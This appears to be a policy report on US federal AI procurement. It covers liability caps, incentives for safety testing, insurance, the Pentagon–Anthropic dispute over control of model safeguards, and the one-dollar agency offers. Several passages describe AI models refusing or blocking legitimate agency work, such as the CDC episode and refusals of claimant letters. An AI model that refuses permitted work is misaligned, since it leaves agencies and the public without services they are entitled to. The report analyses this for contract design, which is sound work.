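A breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the US government's workforce, gives an idea of the costs. In 2015 the agency disclosed that intruders had stolen the records of about 22 million people. The government awarded a $133 million contract for identity protection and related services. People affected also sued OPM and KeyPoint, a background-check contractor whose stolen login details the intruders had used. In a 2022 settlement, the government paid $60 million and KeyPoint's successor paid $3 million. The split shows how much of the bill can stay with taxpayers when a contractor is involved, though it doesn't measure relative fault because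 it came from a settlement.

A claimant whose file leaks from the benefits office would struggle to get compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over negligence by its employees but not by independent contractors. The Privacy Act allows damages only when an agency acted intentionally or willfully and the person suffered a financial loss. The claimant could sue the supplier under state law, but would have to show that the supplier owed a duty of care and breached it. The contract can require the supplier to indemnify the agency, which means repaying what the agency has to pay others, but it can't settle every such claim in advance.

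### Termination and the 25% cap

If the supplier can't or won't repair the model, the agency can end the contract. It can terminate for cause if the supplier has seriously failed. The government then owes nothing for services it hasn't accepted and can claim its other legal remedies, which may include the extra cost of a replacement. The agency can also terminate for convenience without showing fault, but the government must then pay for work already done and for reasonable charges that result from the termination. If a court later finds that the agency lacked good cause, the court treats the termination as one for convenience.

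Decommissioning costs, the costs of taking the system out of use, arise in either case. The agency may have to move its data, remove the model from other software and rebuild its procedures. Under the March draft, the supplier had to pay these costs without limit if the agency terminated for breach of the "unbiased AI principles". In June, according to Crowell & Moring, GSA changed this so that the supplier would pay only if it had received specific written notice and failed to fix the problem. GSA also added a cap, which the contracting officer would set as a percentage of the contract's value, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final version sets the cap at 25% of the affected task or delivery order.

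The invented purchase has a base-year order of $24 million, so the cap is $6 million. If decommissioning costs $9 million, the supplier pays $6 million and the agency pays the other $3 million. If the agency terminates for convenience to avoid a lawsuit, the provision doesn't apply and the agency probably pays the full $9 million.

Under the cap, an agency has much less protection on small orders. If it has ordered $400,000 of tokens, it could recover at most $100,000, even if it has built an expensive case system around the model. A contract with no spending commitment lets the agency suspend use at little cost, but the agency may also be able to claim very little if it has to dismantle the system.

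Termination also puts evidence at risk. Legal 500 reports that when a contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data, including backups, caches and any specially trained versions of the model, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. After an incident, the contracting officer should send that direction before the termination takes effect. Otherwise, the contract could require the supplier to delete material the investigators need.

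### Why a small liability does not pay for safety work

Liability can also affect what a supplier does before an incident. Suppose the $4 million of yearly safety work in the hypothetical purchase cuts the chance of a $100 million incident from 10% to 2% a year. The expected yearly loss falls from $10 million to $2 million, so the work saves $8 million a year on average, twice its cost.

The supplier has less reason to do the safety work if it pays only part of the loss. Suppose its total liability is capped at $6 million, the size of the GSA cap, although the GSA cap covers only decommissioning. Safety work then reduces the supplier's expected bill by 8% of $6 million, or $0.48 million. Under a fixed price, a supplier that thinks only about this contract will skip the work and keep the $4 million if nobody checks.

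If L is the most the supplier would have to pay, the work saves the supplier 0.08L a year, or $4 million when L is $50 million.

| Supplier's liability for the incident | Its expected yearly saving from the work | Its gain or loss after spending $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.40 million | −$3.60 million |
| $6 million | $0.48 million | −$3.52 million |
| $18 million | $1.44 million | −$2.56 million |
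| $50 million | $4.00 million | $0 |
| $100 million | $8.00 million | +$4.00 million |

The $5 million row is for the rival that leaves out safety work and charges $20 million a year. A cap set as a percentage of price falls when the price does, so the bidder that has done least to prevent an incident also owes least if one happens. In the $18 million row, the cap applies to all three years' value but is still far short of $50 million. A fixed dollar limit based on the likely loss would avoid this problem.

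The table assumes that the supplier always pays for an incident. If the agency could prove its claim only half the time, the supplier would need to face $100 million of liability to break even. A small integrator with $10 million in assets might be unable to pay even a fifth of the $50 million. Promising more than it can pay would have little effect on its behaviour.

The table leaves out other reasons for developers to be careful. If an incident would cost the developer $44 million in lost business, preventing it would be worth another $3.52 million a year, just enough to make up the shortfall in the $6 million row. A loss that large is possible after a well-publicised failure but unlikely after one that only the benefits office notices.

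Higher supplier liability raises the price the agency pays. A supplier that does the work and accepts $50 million of liability still has a 2% chance of paying it, so it will add at least $1 million to its price. The agency then pays $25 million and keeps an expected loss of $1 million, for a total expected cost of $26 million. If the supplier skips the work and bears no liability, the agency pays at least $20 million and has an expected loss of $10 million, for a total of at least $30 million.

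The agency can reach the same $26 million by paying $24 million for the service and the safety work, checking that the work happens, and bearing the remaining $2 million of expected loss itself. Large liabilities are therefore most useful for work the agency can't check. A supplier that bills honestly and is repaid for testing through a separate line item saves nothing by skipping a test, so even a $6 million liability gives it some reason to do the work.

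### Indemnity and the government contractor defence

Some suppliers ask the government to indemnify them against liability. An ordinary agency usually can't agree, because federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, and an open-ended indemnity could exceed any amount appropriated. Developers also usually require their customers to indemnify them, but for the same reason, the standard commercial terms make that requirement unenforceable against the government.

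Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, is an important exception. It lets certain agencies indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" when this would help national defence. Agencies have used it for work involving hazards such as rocket fuel and nuclear material. The government pays losses above the contractor's insurance, including third-party claims for death, injury and property damage. It pays even if the contractor was careless, but the main exclusion is for willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's principal officials.

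A benefits office is unlikely to qualify, and a leaked file may not count as injury or property damage. A military agency that used a frontier model to help control weapons would have a stronger case. Suppose its supplier has insurance for $30 million of the $100 million loss and an indemnity for the rest. The $4 million of safety work then saves the supplier and its insurer only $2.4 million a year. The indemnity may persuade a cautious company to take on useful work, but the agency should make the safety work a separate contractual duty and check that the supplier does it.

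The SAFETY Act of 2002 caps the liability of sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology for claims arising from an act of terrorism. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the product and decides how much insurance the seller must carry, and the cap equals that amount. This could matter for a model that helps to detect attacks on a power grid, but it wouldn't help with an accidental leak at the benefits office. The review gives the seller a reason to test the product thoroughly before applying, but the cap reduces what the seller gains from preventing losses above its insurance.

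The third protection, the government contractor defence, comes from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Court held that a contractor can avoid state-law liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about but the government didn't.

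A developer selling a standard chatbot would struggle to meet the first condition, since the agency approved no specifications for the model. Courts have also disagreed about whether the defence covers non-military products. The defence is more plausible for an integrator that followed an agency's precise design when building filters, standing instructions and connections. An agency that specifies a system in great detail may therefore take on some of the supplier's responsibility to claimants. The defence doesn't stop the agency from bringing its own claim under the contract.

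The duty to warn discourages contractors from hiding known dangers, because a contractor that does so loses the defence. But it covers only dangers the contractor knows about, so a contractor that tests less has less to disclose. In the earlier example, a contractor exposed to $100 million of claimants' lawsuits would save $8 million a year by doing the safety work. If it had a 60% chance of winning with the defence, the saving would fall to $3.2 million and no longer cover the cost of the work.

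KeyPoint tried a related defence in the OPM litigation, arguing that it shared the government's immunity from lawsuits. A federal appeals court rejected this at an early stage in 2019, because the plaintiffs had alleged that KeyPoint broke the privacy standards in its contract. A detailed testing duty may therefore help claimants as well as the agency, since a supplier that ignored it will find it harder to argue that it was only following the government's orders.

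### What insurers will cover

Suppliers can pass some of their liability to insurers, but several insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes a business's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower version removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, a category that includes some invasions of privacy. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, so two suppliers with apparently similar policies may have very different protection.

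Some insurers wanted to go further. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies excluding AI liabilities. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion covered any actual or alleged use of AI, which would be drastic for a company whose whole product is a model. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

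Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a model performs much worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. Such a policy could help if an update makes a model worse, though the insurer needs a reliable test of the model's original performance. Ordinary cyber policies often cover the cost of investigating a data breach and notifying people, but the agency should check whether they also cover a model disclosing files without a break-in.

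The cover available may also be too small for a major developer. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only three of the $100 million incidents in the invented purchase. Insurers normally rely on claims not all arriving at once, but one fault in a widely used model could affect hundreds of customers simultaneously.

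Insurance affects the supplier's incentive to prevent incidents as well as its ability to pay for them. With a $50 million policy and a $1 million deductible, the supplier saves only $80,000 a year by doing the $4 million of safety work, unless the insurer lowers its premium in return. An insurer can restore much of the incentive by inspecting the tests and setting its premium accordingly, which is the argument for making insurance or a bond compulsory. If the premium is flat, the supplier can pay for an incident but has little more reason to prevent one.

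## Deciding who controls the safeguards: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract that pays for a model's safeguards also needs to specify who may set, change or remove them. Testing duties, liability caps and insurance policies are based on the safeguards staying roughly as they were when the parties signed. But a supplier may tighten a filter after an incident somewhere else, or an agency may find that the filter blocks its ordinary work. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who controls the safeguards in early 2026, and two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about what the government could do to the company.

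### Two limits that existed only on paper

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The $200 million prototype agreement of July 2025 was in addition to these arrangements.

The fullest account of the relationship is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had only a weak form of the second layer, a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitor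 couldn't interrupt the model.

The military's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The court found that these limits were purely contractual. Once Claude was on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't alter it, shut it down or see how the military used it.

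A restriction built into a model, by contrast, can block a request without anyone at the developer reading it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to let the agency do its work.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, one of its AI platforms, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. He also told the department to use models free of usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman reads this instruction as covering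 the safeguards inside a model as well as the contract terms.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft wording with the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

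On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The military could keep using Claude for up to six months. The formal supply chain risk designations followed in early March under two statutes.

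On 4 March, after the designations, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close". He may have been too optimistic, but he evidently thought that redrafting could resolve the remaining disagreement.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It has disclosed only parts of the text, which Tillipman analyses. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use", and the agreement limits surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI says the agreement refers to those rules "as they exist today". If so, loosening the rules later might not let the Pentagon do more under the agreement, but outsiders can't check this without the full text.

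After protests from the public and from AI companies' employees, OpenAI announced amendments on 2 March. Under them, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, need a new agreement before they can use it. The word "intentionally" gives the Pentagon a lot of room to interpret the ban. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign group's contacts and receives a list that includes 300 Americans, whether the Pentagon has broken the ban depends on how it describes the task.

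OpenAI relies mainly on what it calls its safety stack. The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI controls access and monitoring and can update the classifiers that sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable. Its security-cleared staff also take part.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Two prohibited uses, named in the usage policy | "Any lawful use", with references to existing law and Pentagon policy |
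| First interpreter | Disputed | The Pentagon |
| Access to the running model | None for Anthropic | Controlled by OpenAI |
| Technical enforcement | None for the two limits | Safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates |

OpenAI conceded more on paper but seems to have kept more practical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic could only object to uses it learned about, while OpenAI's classifiers can block a request immediately. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the model in the middle of an operation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ability to change its safeguards. The disclosed terms also don't settle which side prevails if a classifier blocks something lawful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they do not get to make operational decisions, and said he hoped the government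 would tolerate the safety stack because the models were good. OpenAI's control therefore depends on its bargaining position, which could weaken if a competitor offers an equally good model without the safeguards.

### Remedies under each type of agreement

A limit on use does little for a supplier that can't enforce it, and what the supplier can enforce depends on the type of agreement. Under an ordinary federal contract, the usual remedy is money after a breach. A supplier would struggle to show a loss, since the agency has presumably paid for all the prohibited use.

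Anthropic's prototype agreement was an other transaction agreement, so it was up to the parties to write any remedies. They could have named an arbiter who rules within 48 hours or included no remedies at all. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which type of agreement it signed, so outsiders can't tell what either side could do about a breach.

When the model reaches the military through an integrator, the developer's limits on its use are in its commercial agreement with the integrator. Michael cited such terms when he complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military use that the main contractor's agreement clearly permitted. The California court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to it.

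Ending the agreement is a poor remedy too, because it withdraws the model from every use, and only after a forbidden use has happened. It may also be impossible. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Both of Anthropic's lawsuits challenged the government's power to exclude the company. Neither alleged breach of contract, so the rulings don't show how a court would enforce a usage limit.

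### Two rulings under two statutes

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk in 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings are opaque.

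She also found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment. If they really feared sabotage, they had little reason to threaten to force Anthropic to supply Claude, to keep negotiating after the designation, or to discuss working together on its new model, Mythos. The government had also denied Anthropic a proper hearing before acting. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

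The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The case concerned a different statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training restrictions into Claude was a way of manipulating its design, according to the National Law Review. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the definition depended on what the company did, not on its motive.

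The statute also requires the government to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could remove Claude altogether instead of reviewing its uses one system at a time. It rejected the retaliation claim because it read the record as showing that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's public statements.

The two courts agree that Anthropic had no hostile motive but disagree about why the Pentagon excluded it. Lin stressed that Anthropic couldn't technically enforce the two limits, while the majority stressed Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Both can be true, because Claude's training is separate from the usage policy. The majority's case then depends largely on what Anthropic might build into a later model. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model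 before approving it. Those tests reduce the danger, though they could miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual conditions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" follows a list of hostile acts and should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even a lawful one applied in good faith. The National Law Review adds that a software company might qualify for exclusion because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. These are predictions about how far the government could go, and it has not yet excluded anyone for sending out an update.

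The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. The exclusion also applied long before the judges decided whether it was lawful. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A supplier can't count on a court to preserve its contract while it challenges an exclusion.

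Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had apparently not decided by early December 2026.

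### Reliability limits and policy limits

The military has a good argument that doesn't depend on suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the brief that the America First Policy Institute filed in support of the government. The institute argues that a supplier's power to withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it can itself be an operational risk. A commander who has planned an operation around a model can't replace it halfway through. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Officials, unlike a company, are also accountable to voters for the use of force. The CDC's trouble with Claude shows that safeguards can accidentally block legitimate public work,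 although that case involved a general commercial model.

Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic proposed a procedure under which the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He considered this an approval role in military operations, while Lin described it as an offer to permit exceptions. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the call is a concession if the use is otherwise banned but gives Anthropic a veto if every lawful use is allowed. Either way, the procedure would work badly in an overnight emergency.

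Anthropic makes two rather different claims. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. The developer has probably tested its model more than anyone else and has seen it fail in ways that a customer hasn't. The Pentagon can check this by running its own tests, and better results from a later model could remove the objection.

The objection to mass surveillance is also partly technical, because Anthropic believed Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it is mostly a view about what the law should allow, and training a model gives a company no special authority on that. A company can still decline to sell its product for a purpose it objects to, just as the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Testing cannot settle this disagreement, so a contract needs separate procedures for limits based on reliability and limits based on policy.

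### The ban on refusals in GSA's March draft

The same question came up in civilian purchasing. The March 2026 draft of the GSA LLM clause would have required suppliers to allow their AI systems to be used for any lawful government purpose, and would have prohibited the systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

The ban on refusals could have prohibited safeguards that an agency badly needs. Suppose a developer trains its model not to disclose one claimant's file to another person. Unless a law or the contract requires that safeguard, it is the developer's discretionary policy. The benefits office would then have paid to test a safeguard that the supplier arguably had to remove.

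GSA later dropped the ban, sensibly, so a refusal is no longer a breach merely because it comes from the supplier's policy. But an agency still needs to know what the model will refuse and whom to call when it refuses something useful, and the agency has to settle both in the order it places.

### Why exclusion makes safeguards a worse investment

If a restriction built into a model can contribute to a supplier's exclusion, the supplier has less reason to pay for one. Suppose a new safeguard costs $1 million and would save the supplier $1.5 million in expected incident costs, a net gain of $500,000. If building it also adds a 2% chance of an exclusion that would cost the supplier $50 million, the expected cost of exclusion is $1 million, and the net gain becomes an expected loss of $500,000.

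A cautious supplier could respond by writing a limit into the contract but not building it into the model. This would be bad for safety because a contract term can't stop a prohibited use while it is happening. It might not protect the supplier either, since Anthropic's two limits were contractual and the Pentagon still excluded the company.

The deterrent effect may be small, though there is only one case to judge from. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's safeguards on the same day that it broke with Anthropic, so it doesn't punish every restriction. Developers also build safeguards for millions of other customers. And exclusion hasn't ruined Anthropic, whose reported valuation had risen above $900 billion by the time of the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The company did tell Lin, however, that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The deterrent is probably strongest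 for a small supplier that sells mainly to the government, because it can't replace the lost sales.

Clear drafting should reduce the risk. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared losing functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary", according to the Associated Press (2026). An agency would find it harder to claim that a contract authorised a use the contract expressly excluded.

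### Terms for setting and changing a safeguard

The specimen below applies these ideas to the invented benefits office, again with made-up numbers.

> 1. **List.** An annex lists each use the Supplier prohibits and each kind of request it designed the model to refuse. It marks each entry as a reliability limit or a policy limit and gives the reason. All other lawful uses within the order are permitted.
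> 2. **Changes.** Either party may propose a change to the list with 30 days' notice and supporting evidence. A change takes effect when both agree. The Supplier may tighten a safeguard immediately to prevent serious harm, but the change lapses after ten days unless the Agency accepts it.
> 3. **Blocked permitted use.** If a safeguard blocks a permitted use, the Agency's staff handle the case and the Supplier corrects the fault within two working days. If the model refuses more than 1% of a day's letters, the Supplier pays for the manual work above that level.
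> 4. **Cost.** The party that requests a change pays to build and test it. If the Supplier removes a safeguard at the Agency's request, it is not liable for losses the safeguard would have prevented.
> 5. **Disagreement.** For a reliability limit, an expert named at signature decides within ten working days whether the evidence still supports it. For a policy limit, either party may end the affected use, and the Supplier keeps the rest of the service running for 90 days at the existing price.

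Claimants sometimes describe violence or self-harm in their letters, and a model may refuse to process them. If it refuses 1% of the 2,000 letters that arrive each day, staff have to read 20 more. One person can read 40 letters a day and costs $400, so this costs the office $200 a day. If an update raised refusals to 25%, the model would refuse 500 letters a day. The supplier would then owe for the 480 above the original 20, which would take 12 people to read and cost $4,800 a day. The supplier would have a strong reason to repair the filter quickly, but it could keep the filter on during the repair.

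The supplier will probably object to the list, because a model's refusals come partly from its training and nobody can predict all of them. The first paragraph therefore covers only the refusals the supplier designed, and the third covers the rest. The supplier may also say that it can't maintain a special filter for one office. If so, the office should find that out before award, when it can still choose another supplier.

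A military unit can't wait two working days and may have no staff to take over the task, so its contract should settle exceptions before an operation begins. For reliability limits, the contract could name an officer who may lift a safeguard immediately and must report this to the supplier afterwards. It should also fix the model version for the whole operation, so that no update can introduce a new refusal, and require a second model to be kept ready. If the supplier can't see how the military uses its model, an auditor with security clearance could check the records for prohibited uses and report only whether there were any.

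None of this would have made Anthropic and the Pentagon agree about surveillance. If neither side will change its position on a policy limit, the contract can only expose the disagreement before award and set the terms for ending the relationship. A contracting officer probably can't promise that the government will never use its power to exclude a supplier, since Congress granted that power by statute. But the officer can record in the contract that the agency knew about each restriction, tested the model with it in place and accepted it. A supplier facing exclusion could then point to the 90-day exit as a less intrusive measure that the government had already agreed to.

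## Judging a very low bid: the one-dollar offers to US agencies

A 90-day exit helps only an agency that can afford to switch suppliers. A bidder that expects switching to be too expensive for the agency can charge very little at first and recover the loss later. In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered their main products to US federal agencies for a dollar or less, and in autumn 2026 the agencies began to learn what they would pay next.

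### What counts as buying-in

According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026), a supplier is "buying in" when it bids below its anticipated costs and expects either to raise the price after award, for instance through unnecessary or overpriced changes, or to recover the loss through follow-on contracts "at artificially high prices."

The FAR doesn't forbid a price below cost, and such a price isn't buying-in by itself. The definition also seems to exclude a supplier that loses money in the first year and then charges its ordinary commercial price. An agency that suspects buying-in would need evidence of what the supplier expected, and will rarely have it.

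The rules therefore rely mostly on prevention. The contracting officer should seek a price commitment for as much of the programme as practical, through a multi-year contract or priced options. The officer must also prevent the supplier from recovering its losses through changes, or through follow-on contracts in which the government analyses the supplier's costs. The protection for follow-on contracts is seriously limited for frontier AI because it depends on cost analysis, and agencies usually buy model access as a commercial service without seeing the supplier's costs.

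The definition was still in the official FAR on 13 March 2026, but an agency may be following different text. The administration is rewriting the FAR, and agencies are adopting the new text through class deviations before formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*. The new model text for Part 3, which covers improper business practices such as buying-in, came out on 11 September 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). A contracting officer should check the agency's own deviation before relying on the old wording.

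### Efficiency, error or a plan

Suppose a rival bids $10 million for the first year of the hypothetical purchase, which an ordinary supplier can provide for $24 million. The rival might have one of three reasons for bidding so low.

A very low bidder may have lower costs than its rivals, which is more plausible in AI than in most industries. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen roughly tenfold a year, according to Zee News' *McKinsey flags looming AI spending surge for US agencies*. A developer about to release a smaller model that does the same job could undercut everyone else and still make money.

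The rival may have bid low by mistake. If it planned for 800 letters a day instead of 2,000, and its costs rise in proportion to the number of letters, it would expect the service to cost $8 million instead of $20 million. If it also priced only half the safety work, its total would be exactly $10 million. Such a mistake can harm the agency as much as a dishonest plan, because a supplier that is losing money may skip tests in either case.

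Or the rival may know that it will lose money and plan to recover it from the agency later. It may instead plan to recover the loss elsewhere, for example by selling the agency related products or by using the agency's name to attract other customers. This second plan isn't buying-in as the FAR defines it, and it may not harm the agency.

Contracting officers usually check whether a price is too high by comparing it with other bids, past prices and the agency's own estimate. This comparison would show that $10 million is far below $24 million, but not why. To find out, the agency needs a cost realism analysis, which checks whether the bid includes enough staff, hours and computing for the promised work.

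Agencies don't normally analyze cost realism for fixed-price bids. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAC 2005-82* (2015) allowed it for ordinary fixed-price competitions only in exceptional cases, such as when bidders might not fully understand a new requirement. Red-teaming a frontier model should qualify. The rewritten rules in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 15 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) keep sections on cost realism and unbalanced pricing. Pricing is unbalanced when the total looks acceptable but one line item is much too high or too low.

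An agency generally can't mark down a fixed-price bid for being too low unless it announced in its invitation to bid that it would examine whether prices were realistic. Even then, it can't add the shortfall to the bidder's price. It can only treat the shortfall as a risk that the work won't get done.

The benefits office could learn a lot about a low bid by asking for the hours and computing behind the safety work, the price the bidder charges private customers of similar size, and a firm price for the second and third years. An efficient bidder should be able to provide all three. A mistaken bidder will often reveal its mistake in the first answer. If the rival says it will do the full $4 million of safety work, for example, it is offering a $20 million service for $6 million and should be able to explain how. A bidder that plans to recover its loss will have the most trouble with the third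 request.

These checks can fail if a company with generous investors commits itself to a losing price for all three years and then runs out of money. Many agencies would also struggle to carry out the checks. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials reported that AI costs were hard to understand and that they had trouble getting technical experts to evaluate proposals.

### How a $10 million bid becomes $73 million

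The rival leaves its renewal price open, while the ordinary bidder has priced the first year and both option years at $24 million each, for a total of $72 million. After the first year, the agency could replace the rival with another supplier for $48 million over the remaining two years. Suppose its switching cost would be a further $15 million: $6 million to rebuild the connections to its case files, $4 million to retrain staff, $3 million to run two systems side by side and $2 million to test the new model.

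The agency should be willing to pay up to $63 million to stay with the rival, since switching would cost the same. If the rival charges that much, the agency pays $73 million over three years, $1 million more than the bid it rejected as too expensive.

| Switching cost | Most the rival can charge for years two and three | Three-year total | Compared with $72 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $48 million | $58 million | −$14 million |
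| $5 million | $53 million | $63 million | −$9 million |
| $14 million | $62 million | $72 million | $0 |
| $15 million | $63 million | $73 million | +$1 million |
| $30 million | $78 million | $88 million | +$16 million |

The low bid costs the agency more only if the switching cost exceeds the first-year discount of $14 million. A rival with ordinary costs that does all the work spends $72 million over three years and needs a switching cost of at least $14 million to break even. If the switching cost is $15 million, the rival earns $1 million, which is a poor return for the risk. If it leaves out the safety work, it spends $60 million and earns $13 million. The low bid therefore makes much more sense for a supplier that also intends to skip the tests.

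The $63 million is the most the rival could charge, and it may charge less if it worries about its reputation or the agency bargains well. If the two sides split the $15 million equally, the agency pays $55.5 million for the last two years and $65.5 million in total, which is still a good deal. An agency could reasonably accept the low bid if it expects switching to another vendor to cost little, but it should estimate that cost before award and include the cost of testing a replacement.

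At a first-year price of $1, the discount is almost the full $24 million. The agency is worse off only if switching would cost it more than that.

### The dollar offers of August 2025

GSA announced on 6 August 2025 that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Six days later, it announced that all three branches of government could have Claude at the same price. Google followed on 21 August with Gemini at $0.47 per agency, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform* (2025). In September, xAI offered Grok for $0.42 over 18 months and Meta charged nothing, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok AI to be used by US government* (2025) reports.

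| | First offer, per agency | First offer ends | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 30 September 2026 | 50% off token prices to 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 31 October 2026, after an extension | 40% off token prices |
| Google | $0.47 | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Not announced |

(Some later news reports give Anthropic's price as $1 per user, but GSA's original announcement says per agency.)

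These prices are clearly not estimates of cost. Jacobs's *US government strikes $1 ChatGPT deal* reports that OpenAI's executives said they wanted to keep government workers from being left behind and that agencies had no duty to renew. OpenAI may also have wanted future sales. FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports that Google's package also included 20% off some of its cloud services, which gave Google another way to earn money from agencies that used the discount.

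By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Far fewer people use the products than have access to them. OpenAI counted just over a million users, including those in state and local governments. Some orders also covered very short periods. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission paid $1 for 85 days of Claude, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

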